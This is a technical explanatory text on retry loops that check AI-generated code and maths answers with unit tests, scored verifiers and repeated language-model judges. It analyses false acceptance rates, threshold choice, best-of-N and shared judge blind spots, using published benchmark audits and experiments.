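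The best cap was much higher for some models than for others, particularly when the penalty for a wrong program was small. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply with the number of attempts. It rose much more slowly with the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. A possible reason, based on the two-type model, is that when a generator often fails on tasks it can solve, each failure is weaker evidence that the task is hard, so the best cap can be higher. For example, suppose that half of the tasks are hard with p = 0.05, f is 0.1 and L equals B. The best cap is 2 if the generator solves easy tasks with probability 0.9, but 4 if it solves them with probability 0.5.

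With a smoother spread of difficulties, the best cap has a simple formula. If success rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and τ = 1, the chance of success at attempt k is 1/(k + 1), the same as with a proof checker, whatever f is. That attempt is worth making as long as

k < (B − c)/(fL + c),

or k < B/(fL) if attempts are free. With L = 4B, tests that accept 3% of wrong programs justify 8 attempts, and tests that accept 0.3% justify 83. With f = 0, only the attempt cost limits the number, as it did for proofs.

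The best cap also depends on what happens if the loop reaches it without accepting a program. The calculations so far value that outcome at zero, but a user could pass the task to a stronger model or a programmer. If this fallback is worth W on average, then relative to it, accepting a correct program gains only B − W and accepting a wrong one loses L + W. In the two-type model with L = B, a fallback worth half of B lowers the best cap from 2 to 1.

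Nobody has measured L/B for real software. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the harm from a subtle bug is hard to compare with the labour a correct program saves, and can be far larger in code that affects security. Their experiment therefore shows that a low cap can be best over a plausible range of ratios, but it doesn't give a number to use elsewhere. They also didn't test loops that repair a program after it passes or that deliberately vary the attempts.

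### How false acceptances change with capability

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. That rate falls as models get stronger, but the false-acceptance rate f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises. Iyengar computed f in October 2026 from the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released. On HumanEval, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between accuracy and f was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP, where 1 would mean that accuracy and f put the models in the same order.

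Iyengar presents this as a replication, although it measures a different quantity and reuses the same programs. The new data come from CodeContests, where he ran 80,403 programs against the tests that contestants can see and against the full set. The order was the same, but there were only three models.

Both findings can hold because the odds that an accepted program is right are the generator's odds multiplied by τ/f. Take a weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015 and a strong one with p = 0.87 and f = 0.31. The tests accept the strong model's wrong programs about 21 times as often, but its odds of being right before testing are 60 times as high. Its precision is therefore higher, at 96% compared with 88% for the weak model.

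A likely reason for the rise in f is that strong models no longer make the crude mistakes that tests catch easily. Some of the programs counted as wrong may also be acceptable solutions. HumanEval tasks often leave unclear what should happen with unusual input such as an empty list, and the extended tests accept only one answer. These disputed programs pass the original tests, and they make up a larger share of the programs counted as wrong when a model makes few real errors.

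The pattern also appears with a much more recent model. *VeriScale* (2026) strengthened the tests of the Verina benchmark, and GPT-5.5's code score fell from 96.8% to 86.2%. If the scores are shares of programs that pass and the new tests include the old ones, then 13.8% of all programs were wrong, including the 10.6% of all programs that passed only the old tests. f would then be about 77%, even though 89% of the programs the old tests accepted were correct.

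Tests that caught 98% of an old model's mistakes may catch a much smaller share of a new model's, so anyone who switches to a stronger generator should measure f again.

This is easier to correct when the verifier gives scores instead of a pass or fail, because the acceptance threshold can be adjusted, which a fixed set of unit tests doesn't allow. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19. When he adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the count dropped to 9 of 19, which is what chance would produce. The larger model's right and wrong answers had both scored higher, so a stricter threshold for that model removed the effect ("Maths answers scored against an adjustable threshold" explains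 how to choose one). This comparison involves only two generators from the same family.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Stroebl and colleagues removed false rejections from their data, but tests written for real software produce many of them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Three engineers reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024. A submission must pass hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

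OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that the problem description didn't require. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description never mentioned. One such problem came from a change that had fixed three bugs, but its description covered only one.

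On such a problem τ can be close to zero, and retrying doesn't help unless the generator already knows the developers' solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled from the project's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention. The true-acceptance rate of these tests therefore depends partly on what the generator has memorised.

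OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline with a final human check found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and human reviewers found 249. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 4.1% of the tasks according to the pipeline and 9.4% according to the reviewers. The best model was already passing 80.3% of the tasks, so even by the pipeline's lower count, at least 7.7% of the benchmark must be tasks judged broken that it passed. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, and others may come from guessing or remembering what the tests required.

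These audits are good evidence that faulty tests are common, but they can't be used to estimate f. The first examined only problems that a model often failed, so it would have left out problems that looked solved because their tests were lenient. The second started with an automated filter that used failures as one of its criteria, so it may also have missed lenient tests.

Other benchmark builders may find mostly false rejections for the same reason. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the verifiers of its own coding tasks, of which 24 made a verifier reject correct work and 2 made it accept incorrect work. The builders had at first blamed the model in all but one case. The ratio of 24 to 2 probably understates the false acceptances, because people have a reason to check the tests when a good program is rejected, but an accepted bad program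 looks like a success.

Faulty tests are another reason to cap the number of attempts. A long run of rejections may mean that the task is hard, or that its tests reject every correct program. If those tests also accept some wrong programs, any program the loop returns will be wrong.

### What better tests can do

Better tests raise the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe. In the two-type model, lowering f from 0.25 to 0.05 raises the share of correct programs from 72% to 89% when there is no cap on attempts. A cap is then worthwhile only if L is more than three times B, up from 0.6 times. When attempts are free and τ = 1, the best cap depends on f and L only through their product, so tests that accept a fifth as many wrong programs change the cap as much as making each wrong program a fifth as harmful.

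To measure how much real tests can improve, He and colleagues built HARDTESTS, a collection of tests for competition problems, and compared it with the tests in two older collections, CodeContests and TACO. Three models each wrote ten programs for each of 1,253 problems, and the researchers used official tests or the contest websites to determine which programs were correct. The table shows the share of accepted programs that were correct, averaged over four levels of difficulty, with the share for the hardest level in brackets.

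| Generator | CodeContests tests | TACO tests | HARDTESTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 52% (11%) | 61% (18%) | 79% (56%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 62% (24%) | 70% (34%) | 82% (60%) |
| GPT-4o | 85% (58%) | 88% (63%) | 93% (82%) |

The weakest model gained the most. One reason is that weaker models often write programs that give the right output but run too slowly, and the new tests include inputs large enough to expose them. The new tests also rejected fewer correct programs, accepting 96% of GPT-4o's compared with 75% for the TACO tests. This lowers the expected number of attempts per right answer by about a fifth. Stronger models still had higher precision with every set of tests, as Stroebl and colleagues had found. A retry loop would also do worse than these figures suggest, because it keeps retrying the hard problems.

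The method requires an existing solution that can produce the expected outputs. He and colleagues ran up to eight human-written solutions to each problem and kept the outputs on which the solutions agreed. Someone who asks a model for a new program usually has no correct solution to run. The method is more practical when the task is to speed up or translate an existing program, because the old version can supply the outputs.

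When there is no reference solution, a model can write the tests, but the tests may also be wrong. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* describes a recent attempt to train a model to write them.

This 2026 paper compared ways of choosing among many candidate programs for the same problem. When no other tests were available, choosing with an untrained test writer could give worse results as the number of candidates grew, because faulty tests ranked wrong programs above right ones. With the trained test writer, results kept improving. When problems came with a few good tests, 2.64 on average, all the methods improved with more candidates.

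Adding more tests of the same kind soon stops helping much. *MIST-RL* (2026) had a model write 20 tests for each HumanEval+ problem and measured how many planted faults they caught. The first five or so tests caught over 85% of the faults that the full set caught, and around 60% of the checks in the later tests covered only faults that earlier tests had exposed. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) likewise found that the first doubling of the number of tests helped more than any later increase.

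Adding different kinds of tests works better. When He and colleagues used only inputs that a model had written directly, 42% of the programs accepted from the 7B model were correct. Adding inputs from small generator programs, which can produce much larger cases, raised this to 65%. They then asked a model to describe flawed solutions to the problem and write inputs that would make them fail. Adding those inputs raised the share to 79%.

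## Maths answers scored against an adjustable threshold

Unit tests return a pass or a fail, but many verifiers return a score. For example, a language model that checks a maths solution can rate from 0 to 10 how likely the solution is to be correct. Whoever runs the loop picks a threshold, and the loop stops at the first answer that reaches it. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones, so the loop takes longer and usually delivers better answers. In *ROC-n-reroll* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Dorner, Chen and colleagues worked out how this trade-off depends on the verifier.

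### Choosing a threshold with the ROC curve

Suppose the generator solves a maths problem with probability p = 0.1. The scores of its wrong answers follow the normal distribution N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of its right answers follow N(2, 1). A threshold of 2 accepts half of the right answers and 2.3% of the wrong ones, so τ = 0.5 and f = 0.023.

Each threshold gives such a pair of rates, and the ROC curve plots all the pairs, with f on the horizontal axis and τ on the vertical. A threshold low enough to accept every answer gives the top right corner, where f = τ = 1. Raising the threshold moves the point down and to the left along the curve to the origin, where the verifier rejects every answer. If the scores carried no information, right and wrong answers would pass equally often and the curve would be the diagonal. The area under the curve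 is the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for the diagonal and 0.92 in this example.

Each point on the curve determines the expected number of attempts, 1/s, and the precision. For a given p, precision depends only on τ/f, the slope of the line from the origin to the point, and a steeper line means higher precision.

The table gives the results for three thresholds. The last column uses the total-cost formula from the opening section with c = 1 and L = 50.

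| Threshold | τ | f | Expected attempts | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.159 | 4.4 | 0.37 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.023 | 14 | 0.71 | 29 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.0013 | 59 | 0.93 | 62 |

With a threshold of 1, harm from wrong answers accounts for 31 of the total expected cost of 36. With a threshold of 3, the attempts account for 59 of the total of 62. The middle threshold has the lowest expected cost of the three, and it is close to the best possible threshold of about 1.95, where the expected cost is 28.7.

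The best threshold is the score at which accepting an answer and rejecting it have the same expected cost. Rejecting an answer means starting over, which costs 28.7 on average, while accepting it costs 50 times the probability that it is wrong. Accepting therefore costs less if the answer has at least a 43% chance of being right, which corresponds to a score of 1.95. The loop should accept an answer that scores just above this threshold, even though it is more likely wrong than right. About 70% of accepted answers are right because most of them score higher than that.

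Total cost is a poor basis for choosing a threshold on hard problems, because at p = 0.01 it is lowest when the loop accepts everything. The expected cost of a right answer, from the opening section, works better. With p = 0.1 and D = 50 for each wrong answer delivered, the expected cost per right answer is 97, 40 and 67 at the three thresholds, and the best threshold is about 2.2.

On this measure, the best threshold hardly depends on how hard the problem is. It is about 2.0 at p = 0.5 and 2.3 at p = 0.01 if the two score distributions stay the same. On a harder problem, a given score is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, which favours a higher threshold, but starting over also takes more generation, which favours a lower one. The effects nearly cancel, so the same threshold can be used for problems of very different difficulty.

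### Stopping at a threshold or taking the best of N

Many systems use best-of-N instead of a threshold, drawing N candidates and delivering the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues prove that for a single problem, the accuracy of both methods depends only on p and the ROC curve, so two verifiers with the same curve do equally well on it.

For best-of-N the formula is

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) · ∫₀¹ (1 − s(f))^(N − 1) df,

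where s(f) is the acceptance rate at the threshold whose false-acceptance rate is f. To see where it comes from, take one wrong candidate and imagine a threshold at exactly its score. The candidate wins if the other N − 1 all fall below that threshold, which has probability (1 − s)^(N − 1). The integral averages this over the possible scores of a wrong candidate, and the factor N(1 − p) counts how many wrong candidates there are on average. Iyengar derives the same result from the side of the right answers, as Np times the probability that a right candidate outscores all the others.

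In the example, a loop that takes 14 attempts on average is right 71% of the time, while best-of-14 is right 58% of the time. Best-of-N needs 25 candidates to reach 71%. With 59 attempts, the loop is right 93% of the time and best-of-N is right 86% of the time. Best-of-N does worse partly because it draws all N candidates even if the first is excellent, and it has to return one of them even if they are all poor.

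Dorner and colleagues prove that the threshold loop is always at least as accurate as best-of-N with the same average number of attempts if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. The slope at each score is the likelihood of a right answer getting that score divided by the likelihood of a wrong answer getting it. Concavity therefore means that a higher score is never weaker evidence of correctness than a lower one. In the example, the slope is 1 at a score of 1, 7.4 at a score of 2 and 55 at a score of 3.

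The proof in effect treats best-of-N as a loop whose threshold keeps changing. A candidate is chosen only if it scores higher than the other N − 1, so the highest score among those is its threshold. On average this threshold lets through one candidate in N, the same share as the fixed threshold of a loop that takes N attempts. A threshold below the fixed one admits many more wrong answers, but one above it excludes only a few more, because few wrong answers score that high anyway. The variation therefore raises the average f. In the example, f averages 3.3% for best-of-14, compared with 2.3% for the fixed threshold.

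Best-of-N still has practical advantages. The user chooses the number of candidates directly and can generate them all at once. In a threshold loop, the user can control that number only by adjusting the threshold, and candidates are generated one at a time because each score determines whether to continue. Someone who needs a fast answer may prefer 25 candidates at once to an average of 14 in a row.

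### How the highest scores set the limit

The advantage of the threshold loop disappears as the number of attempts grows. Both methods then deliver only answers from the very top of the score range, so both end up with the accuracy of those answers. On the ROC curve the top scores lie next to the origin. If the curve leaves the origin with slope m, then τ is close to mf there, and the precision approaches

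pm/(pm + 1 − p).

Dorner and colleagues prove this limit for both methods. Iyengar describes it as the local precision at the top of the score distribution, meaning the share of the highest-scoring answers that are correct.

In the example with two normal distributions, m is infinite and the limit is 100%. Coarse scores often have a lower limit. If a judge gives its top mark to 60% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, then m = 20. With p = 0.1, a loop that runs until an answer gets the top mark takes 11.5 attempts on average and returns a right answer 69% of the time. No stricter threshold exists, and rejecting some top-marked answers at random would add attempts without improving precision.

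The accuracy of best-of-N rises towards the same 69% as N grows. It is the sum, over all marks, of the chance that the best candidate gets that mark times the share of answers with that mark that are right. If every answer without a top mark gets the same lower mark, best-of-12 is right 47% of the time and best-of-100 69%.

This limit is the precision ceiling with m in place of τ/f. At p = 0.1, a 90% ceiling requires m = 81. If some right answers outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin, and a threshold loop can reach 100% precision with a finite expected number of attempts.

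A high threshold also relies on answers that the generator rarely produces. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) limit this reliance in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* because they consider it unrealistic to aim for answers too far from the generator's ordinary output. They divide each delivered answer's probability under the selection method by its probability in a single attempt, and require the average ratio over delivered answers to be at most β. A threshold loop multiplies the probability of every answer that meets the threshold by 1/s, which is also the loop's expected number of attempts. The loop with a threshold of 3 therefore exceeds any limit below 59.

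Mukherjee and colleagues propose a rule that stays within the limit by sometimes delivering an answer the verifier has rejected. They compare each method's accuracy with that of the most accurate selection the limit allows. Loosening a tight limit at first widens the gap, because the ideal selection improves faster than one that relies on a faulty verifier. Loosening it further can narrow the gap if the verifier is good enough, and eventually has no effect. Their results favour threshold-like rules when the limit is tight and best-of-N when it is loose.

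### When wrong answers get the highest scores

Raising the threshold can make the delivered answers worse when the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of right answers. Suppose right answers still follow N(2, 1), but wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. A right answer still outscores a wrong one 87% of the time, so the verifier looks good in pairwise comparisons.

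| Threshold | Expected attempts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 28 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 175 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1,919 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 31,574 | 0.10 |

Precision peaks near a threshold of 3 and then falls. At a threshold of 6, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so an accepted answer takes more than 30,000 attempts to get and is no more likely to be right than a single unchecked answer. Rejecting answers with suspiciously high scores would barely help, because even at 3.6, the score at which answers are most often right, only 45% are right.

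*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses best-of-N by comparing the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. As N grows, accuracy approaches 100% if the right answers' scores have the heavier upper tail, and 0% if the wrong answers' scores do. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the set with the larger standard deviation has the heavier upper tail, whatever the means. If the standard deviations are equal, the set with the higher mean does.

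Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. This condition doesn't determine the effect of adding more candidates, so accuracy can rise at first and fall later, as in the table, or fall at first and rise later. By Dorner and colleagues' theorem, best-of-N accuracy can't decline when the ROC curve is concave, so a decline means some higher scores are weaker evidence than lower ones. An exploit can also cause a decline, because it scores highly at any threshold ("Answers selected by a learned reward model").

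Yano and colleagues also estimate when the wrong answers catch up. Write μ for the mean score and σ for the standard deviation, with subscripts c for correct and w for wrong answers. The two highest scores are about equal when N reaches

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

In the example, N* is about 3,000, but accuracy under best-of-N peaks at about 43% with some 60 candidates and falls to 26% by 3,000. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only a rough guide to when the wrong answers catch up. It also leaves out p. Here wrong answers outnumber right ones nine to one, which gives them more chances to produce the top score.

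They use N* in a stopping rule that needs no labelled answers. The rule fits two normal distributions to the candidates' scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers. If the other distribution has the larger standard deviation, the rule stops at N* even if the budget allows more. Experiments on synthetic data and real reward-model scores agreed with the theory. But the rule cannot check whether the higher-scoring group is made up of right answers, and N* is very sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. Raising σ_w from 1.5 to 1.6 in the example lowers N* from about 3,000 to about 260.

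Even when best-of-N picks a right answer more often as N grows, the failure rate falls more slowly with an imperfect verifier than with a perfect one. With a perfect verifier, the failure rate is (1 − p)^N, which is 0.2% at p = 0.1 and N = 59. In the original example, where the scores of right and wrong answers have the same standard deviation, best-of-59 still fails 14% of the time. Yano and colleagues show that when scores are normally distributed, the failure rate shrinks roughly like a power of N instead of exponentially.

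In their theory, a limit strictly between 0% and 100% is a rare exception, because normally distributed scores produce one only when right and wrong answers have identical distributions. That conclusion depends on scores being continuous. A judge that marks from 0 to 10 will often give the top mark to both right and wrong answers, and an intermediate limit is then the usual outcome.

### Why small budgets do not predict large ones

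Results depend on how well the verifier identifies obviously bad answers when there are few attempts, and on how well it ranks the best-looking answers when there are many. A verifier can be good at one and bad at the other. For instance, the gain from best-of-1 to best-of-2 depends only on p and the area under the whole ROC curve, while the limit as the number of attempts grows depends only on the curve's slope at the origin.

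Two hypothetical judges score answers to a problem with p = 0.1. At a moderate threshold, both accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and they also match at every lower threshold. The first judge gives all the answers it accepts the same top mark. The second can be made stricter, until it accepts 87.5% of right answers and no wrong ones. The two loops have the same accuracy up to an average of 3.7 attempts, where it reaches 33%. With more attempts, accuracy stays at 33% with the first judge but rises with the second, reaching 100% at an average of 11.4 attempts. Both judges have concave ROC curves.

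Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. If a threshold loop's accuracy is known for every budget up to some number of attempts, and is still rising at that point, its final accuracy could be anywhere from its current level to 100%, even if the curve is concave. Without concavity, accuracy could also fall to zero. They prove a similar result for best-of-N, where two verifiers can perform almost identically up to any chosen N and still have different limits.

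Predicting the results of a large budget therefore requires data from the top of the score range, which take many candidates to collect. With a threshold of 3 in the original example, only one in 740 wrong answers passes, so finding ten that pass takes about 8,200 candidates. Most of the work is generation, because a person needs to check only the roughly 140 candidates that the loop accepts.

### Measurements on GSM8K and MATH500

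Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The models served as both generators and verifiers. A verifier reasoned through each answer and then rated it from 0 to 10. In most experiments it did this five times, and the score was the average, which gives a finer scale than a single rating ("Answers checked several times by language-model judges" covers the other effects of repetition).

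For a few GSM8K problems, they drew 1,000 answers and scored them all. They estimated the ROC curve from these answers, used it to predict the accuracy of both methods, and compared the predictions with simulated runs on the same answers. In one case, Llama-3.2-3B generated the answers, and the verifiers were Llama-3.2-3B itself and a larger Llama 4 model. The predictions were within one percentage point of the simulated accuracy. The threshold loop beat best-of-N with both verifiers, although the smaller verifier's ROC curve was not fully concave.

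On another problem, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, best-of-N had nearly the same accuracy with every verifier up to N = 3, but the accuracies diverged at larger N. The verifiers' ROC curves were alike near the top right corner but had different slopes near the origin, so comparing the verifiers only at small N would have been misleading.

The predictions and the simulations used the same 1,000 answers, so these tests are better evidence that the formulas are correct than that anyone could forecast accuracy in practice. The researchers also chose the first problems that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly, which made the set unusually hard for the generators. On one problem, Llama-3.2-3B was right only 6.7% of the time.

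They then ran both methods on the full test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. The threshold loop stopped after 25 attempts, and a run with no accepted answer by then counted as wrong. On both sets the loop was still more accurate than best-of-N at the same average number of attempts, though best-of-N caught up at larger budgets. On GSM8K, accuracy was the same with either verifier at small budgets but differed at larger ones.

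The theorems cover one problem at a time, so these results on whole test sets are evidence, but not proof, that the advantage of thresholds carries over. An ROC curve from a whole test set can also be misleading, because a verifier may give higher scores to all answers on easy problems. This separates right from wrong answers across the set but doesn't help to choose between answers to the same problem. Iyengar found this on SWE-bench Verified, where a task's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it. The area under the curve was 0.79 when he pooled the tasks and 0.75 within tasks, and the within-task figure is the relevant one for a retry loop because it only compares answers to the same problem.

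## Answers checked several times by language-model judges

A language-model judge can give a different verdict on the same answer if run again, and different judges often disagree, so a retry loop can check a candidate several times before accepting it. Each extra check costs money and rejects more wrong answers, but it can also reject more right ones. Whether an extra check is worth the price depends largely on whether the checks make mistakes on the same answers.

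### When every check must accept

Suppose the loop runs t checks on each candidate and accepts it only if all of them accept. If the checks err independently, a right answer passes them all with probability τ^t and a wrong one with probability f^t. The acceptance rate is then

s_t = τ^t · p + f^t · (1 − p),

and the loop takes 1/s_t attempts on average. Among accepted answers, the odds of wrong to right are

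((1 − p)/p) × (f/τ)^t.

Every check multiplies these odds by f/τ, so more checks improve precision exactly when f is smaller than τ. Zhao and colleagues prove this and also derive the compute required. If a check takes v times as much compute as generating a candidate, an attempt takes as much as 1 + tv generations, and the whole loop takes as much as (1 + tv)/s_t generations on average.

In an example with p = 0.5, f = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and v = 0.5, each check divides the odds of a wrong answer by 4.5.

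| Checks | Expected attempts | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Cost in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 18% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.1% | 6.8 |

Increasing the number of checks from one to three means that each attempt takes the equivalent of 2.5 generations instead of 1.5, and the number of attempts rises by about half. Some of the extra attempts replace wrong answers that a single check would have accepted, and the others replace right answers, only 73% of which pass all three checks.

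Whether the second or third check is worth its price depends on D, the cost of discovering a wrong delivery. The expected cost of a right answer, from the opening section, becomes

(1 + tv + f^t · (1 − p) · D)/(τ^t · p).

In the example, one check is better than none if D is more than 1.7 generations. A second check is worth adding if D is above 9.3, a third if it is above 50 and a fourth if it is above 268. The threshold rises more than fivefold with each further check because fewer wrong answers remain to be caught. Errors are especially harmful when later work builds on the answer ("A long task checked step by step").

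The formula counts all t checks for every candidate, but a loop can stop checking a candidate at the first rejection without changing which answers it accepts. Wrong answers rarely get past the first check in this example, so stopping early lowers the expected cost from 6.8 to 5.4 generations with three checks, and from 4.7 to 4.2 with two. Each check can also cost more than in the example. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.874 generations for one verdict, and at that rate the expected cost of running all three checks every time is 9.8 generations.

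### When the checks share a blind spot

Independence between checks is a strong assumption. For example, a solution to a problem that asks how many four-digit numbers have some property might wrongly count numbers that begin with zero. A judge that makes the same mistake will accept the solution every time, and so will other judges that make it.

Suppose that 5% of wrong answers pass every check. To keep the average f at 0.2, the other 95% must pass each check with probability 0.15/0.95, or about 0.158. The share of wrong answers that pass t checks is then

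0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158^t,

which is 5.4% for three checks, compared with 0.8% if the checks were independent. Half of all candidates are wrong, so 2.7% of candidates are wrong and pass, while 36.5% are right and pass. The wrong share of accepted answers is 2.7/(2.7 + 36.5), or 6.9%.

| Checks | Right answers that pass all | Wrong answers that pass all | Wrong share with the blind spot | Wrong share with independent checks |
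|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 81% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 73% | 5.4% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 66% | 5.1% | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 35% | 5.0% | 12.5% | below 0.001% |

After three checks, nearly all the wrong answers that remain are in the blind spot, so further checks remove almost none of them. But each check still rejects a tenth of the right answers that remain. Only 35% of right answers pass all ten checks, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 12.5%. With enough checks, almost every accepted answer would be wrong. The loop also takes 30 generations with ten checks, compared with 6.4 with three.

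Among answers that have passed every check so far, another check lowers the share that are wrong exactly when the wrong answers are less likely to pass it than the right ones. In the example, a right answer always has a 90% chance of passing the next check. A wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing the first check. If it keeps passing, its chance rises to 37% on the second, 73% on the third and 94% on the fourth, so the third check is the last one that helps.

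These figures suggest a simple test for a shared blind spot, which is to run two checks on each of a set of answers known to be wrong and measure what share of those that pass the first also pass the second. If the errors are independent, this share equals f. If it is well above f, the formula for independent checks will overstate the benefit of repeated checks.

The rise after three checks depends on the checks rejecting right answers at random. Suppose that 90% of right answers pass every check and 10% pass none. Checks after the first then reject no more right answers, and the wrong share falls to 5.3% and stays there. A blind spot always limits what more checks can achieve, but the extra checks do harm only if they keep rejecting right answers.

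The blind spot matters more on hard tasks. With p = 0.1 and the same rates, three checks leave 40% of accepted answers wrong, compared with 9% if the checks were independent. Three is still the best number of checks, because changing p multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by the same factor for every t.

### Accepting by majority vote

A loop could accept an answer when most of the checks accept it, so that one mistaken rejection doesn't eliminate a right answer. If the checks are independent, a majority of three accepts 97% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones in the example. Of the accepted answers, 9.7% are wrong, and the expected cost is equivalent to 4.6 generations. Requiring two checks to agree raises the cost slightly, to 4.7 generations, but reduces the share of accepted answers that are wrong to 4.7%. Requiring agreement works better here because the loop can generate another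 right answer after rejecting one.

The 5% blind spot does less harm under majority voting, because adding votes doesn't cause more right answers to be rejected. With nine votes, 5.4% of accepted answers are wrong, and this share approaches 4.8% as votes are added. These results change when many wrong answers convince most judges.

Iyengar analyses this by giving each answer its own probability of being accepted in one call to a judge. With many calls, a majority accepts nearly every answer whose probability is above one half and rejects nearly every answer below it. Write T_k for the share of right answers that a majority of k calls accepts and F_k for the share of wrong ones. Replacing τ and f by these in the formula for the precision ceiling gives

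pT_k/(pT_k + (1 − p)F_k).

The ceiling therefore depends on the ratio F_k/T_k, and k calls lower it compared with one call exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

In words, majority voting lowers precision when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

Iyengar gives an example with p = 0.4 in which 60% of wrong answers are each accepted by 75% of calls, and the rest by 5%. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. If 90% of right answers are always accepted and 10% never are, voting leaves the acceptance rate of right answers at 90%, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If instead every right answer is accepted by 60% of calls, voting raises the acceptance rate of right answers from 60% to 100%. This outweighs the increase for wrong answers, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

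Iyengar tested the condition on answers that Llama 3.1 70B had given to MATH500 and to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Eight language-model judges had assessed every answer. Each call used one of the eight, chosen at random, and he compared a single call with a majority vote of nine calls.

On MATH500, nine calls raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and the rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03, so the condition holds. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such answers more likely to be accepted.

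The harm was very small, though. About 22% of the answers were wrong, so these rates lower the precision of the pooled answers only from 86.7% to 86.4%. When Iyengar applied the condition to each problem separately, nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly changed. The share of problems solved changed by −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points, depending on the number of candidates, so the extra calls on MATH500 mainly wasted money.

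On GPQA, judges accepted wrong answers 0.75 times as often with nine calls as with one, and right answers 1.07 times as often. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions, and its average rose from 57% to 64%. Using nine calls instead of one increased the share of questions solved by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Extra votes from the same eight judges helped on GPQA but not on the other benchmark, so results on one kind of task don't show how many votes to use on another.

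### Judges from the solver's own family

Someone choosing a judge wants one that rejects the mistakes a particular generator makes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how this depends on the relationship between the two models. They call the generator the solver, and define verifier gain as precision minus the solver's accuracy. In the notation used here,

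gain = τp/s − p = p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s.

Verifier gain is more informative than the judge's accuracy. Suppose the solver is right 90% of the time. A judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero. A judge that accepts 80% of right answers (τ = 0.8) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1) is 81% accurate, but 98.6% of the answers it accepts are right, for a gain of 8.6 percentage points.

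To test verifier gain, Lu and colleagues took the three smallest models from each of four families and paired each of the 12 as solver with each as judge. In each of the 144 pairs, the solver generated answers until the judge accepted one, up to ten attempts. If the judge accepted none, the last attempt counted. Verifier gain predicted the improvement from this loop well. The correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the measure is based on unlimited attempts.

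That makes verifier gain useful for ranking pairs of models, but it can overstate the improvement, because precision after a single round of checking is higher than a retry loop's precision when tasks vary in difficulty. In the two-type model from "Code checked by incomplete unit tests", verifier gain is 28 percentage points, but the loop without a cap improves accuracy by only 16 points.

Across nine benchmarks, models gained least when they judged their own answers, somewhat more when the judge was from the same model family, and most when it was from another family. Models that solved problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

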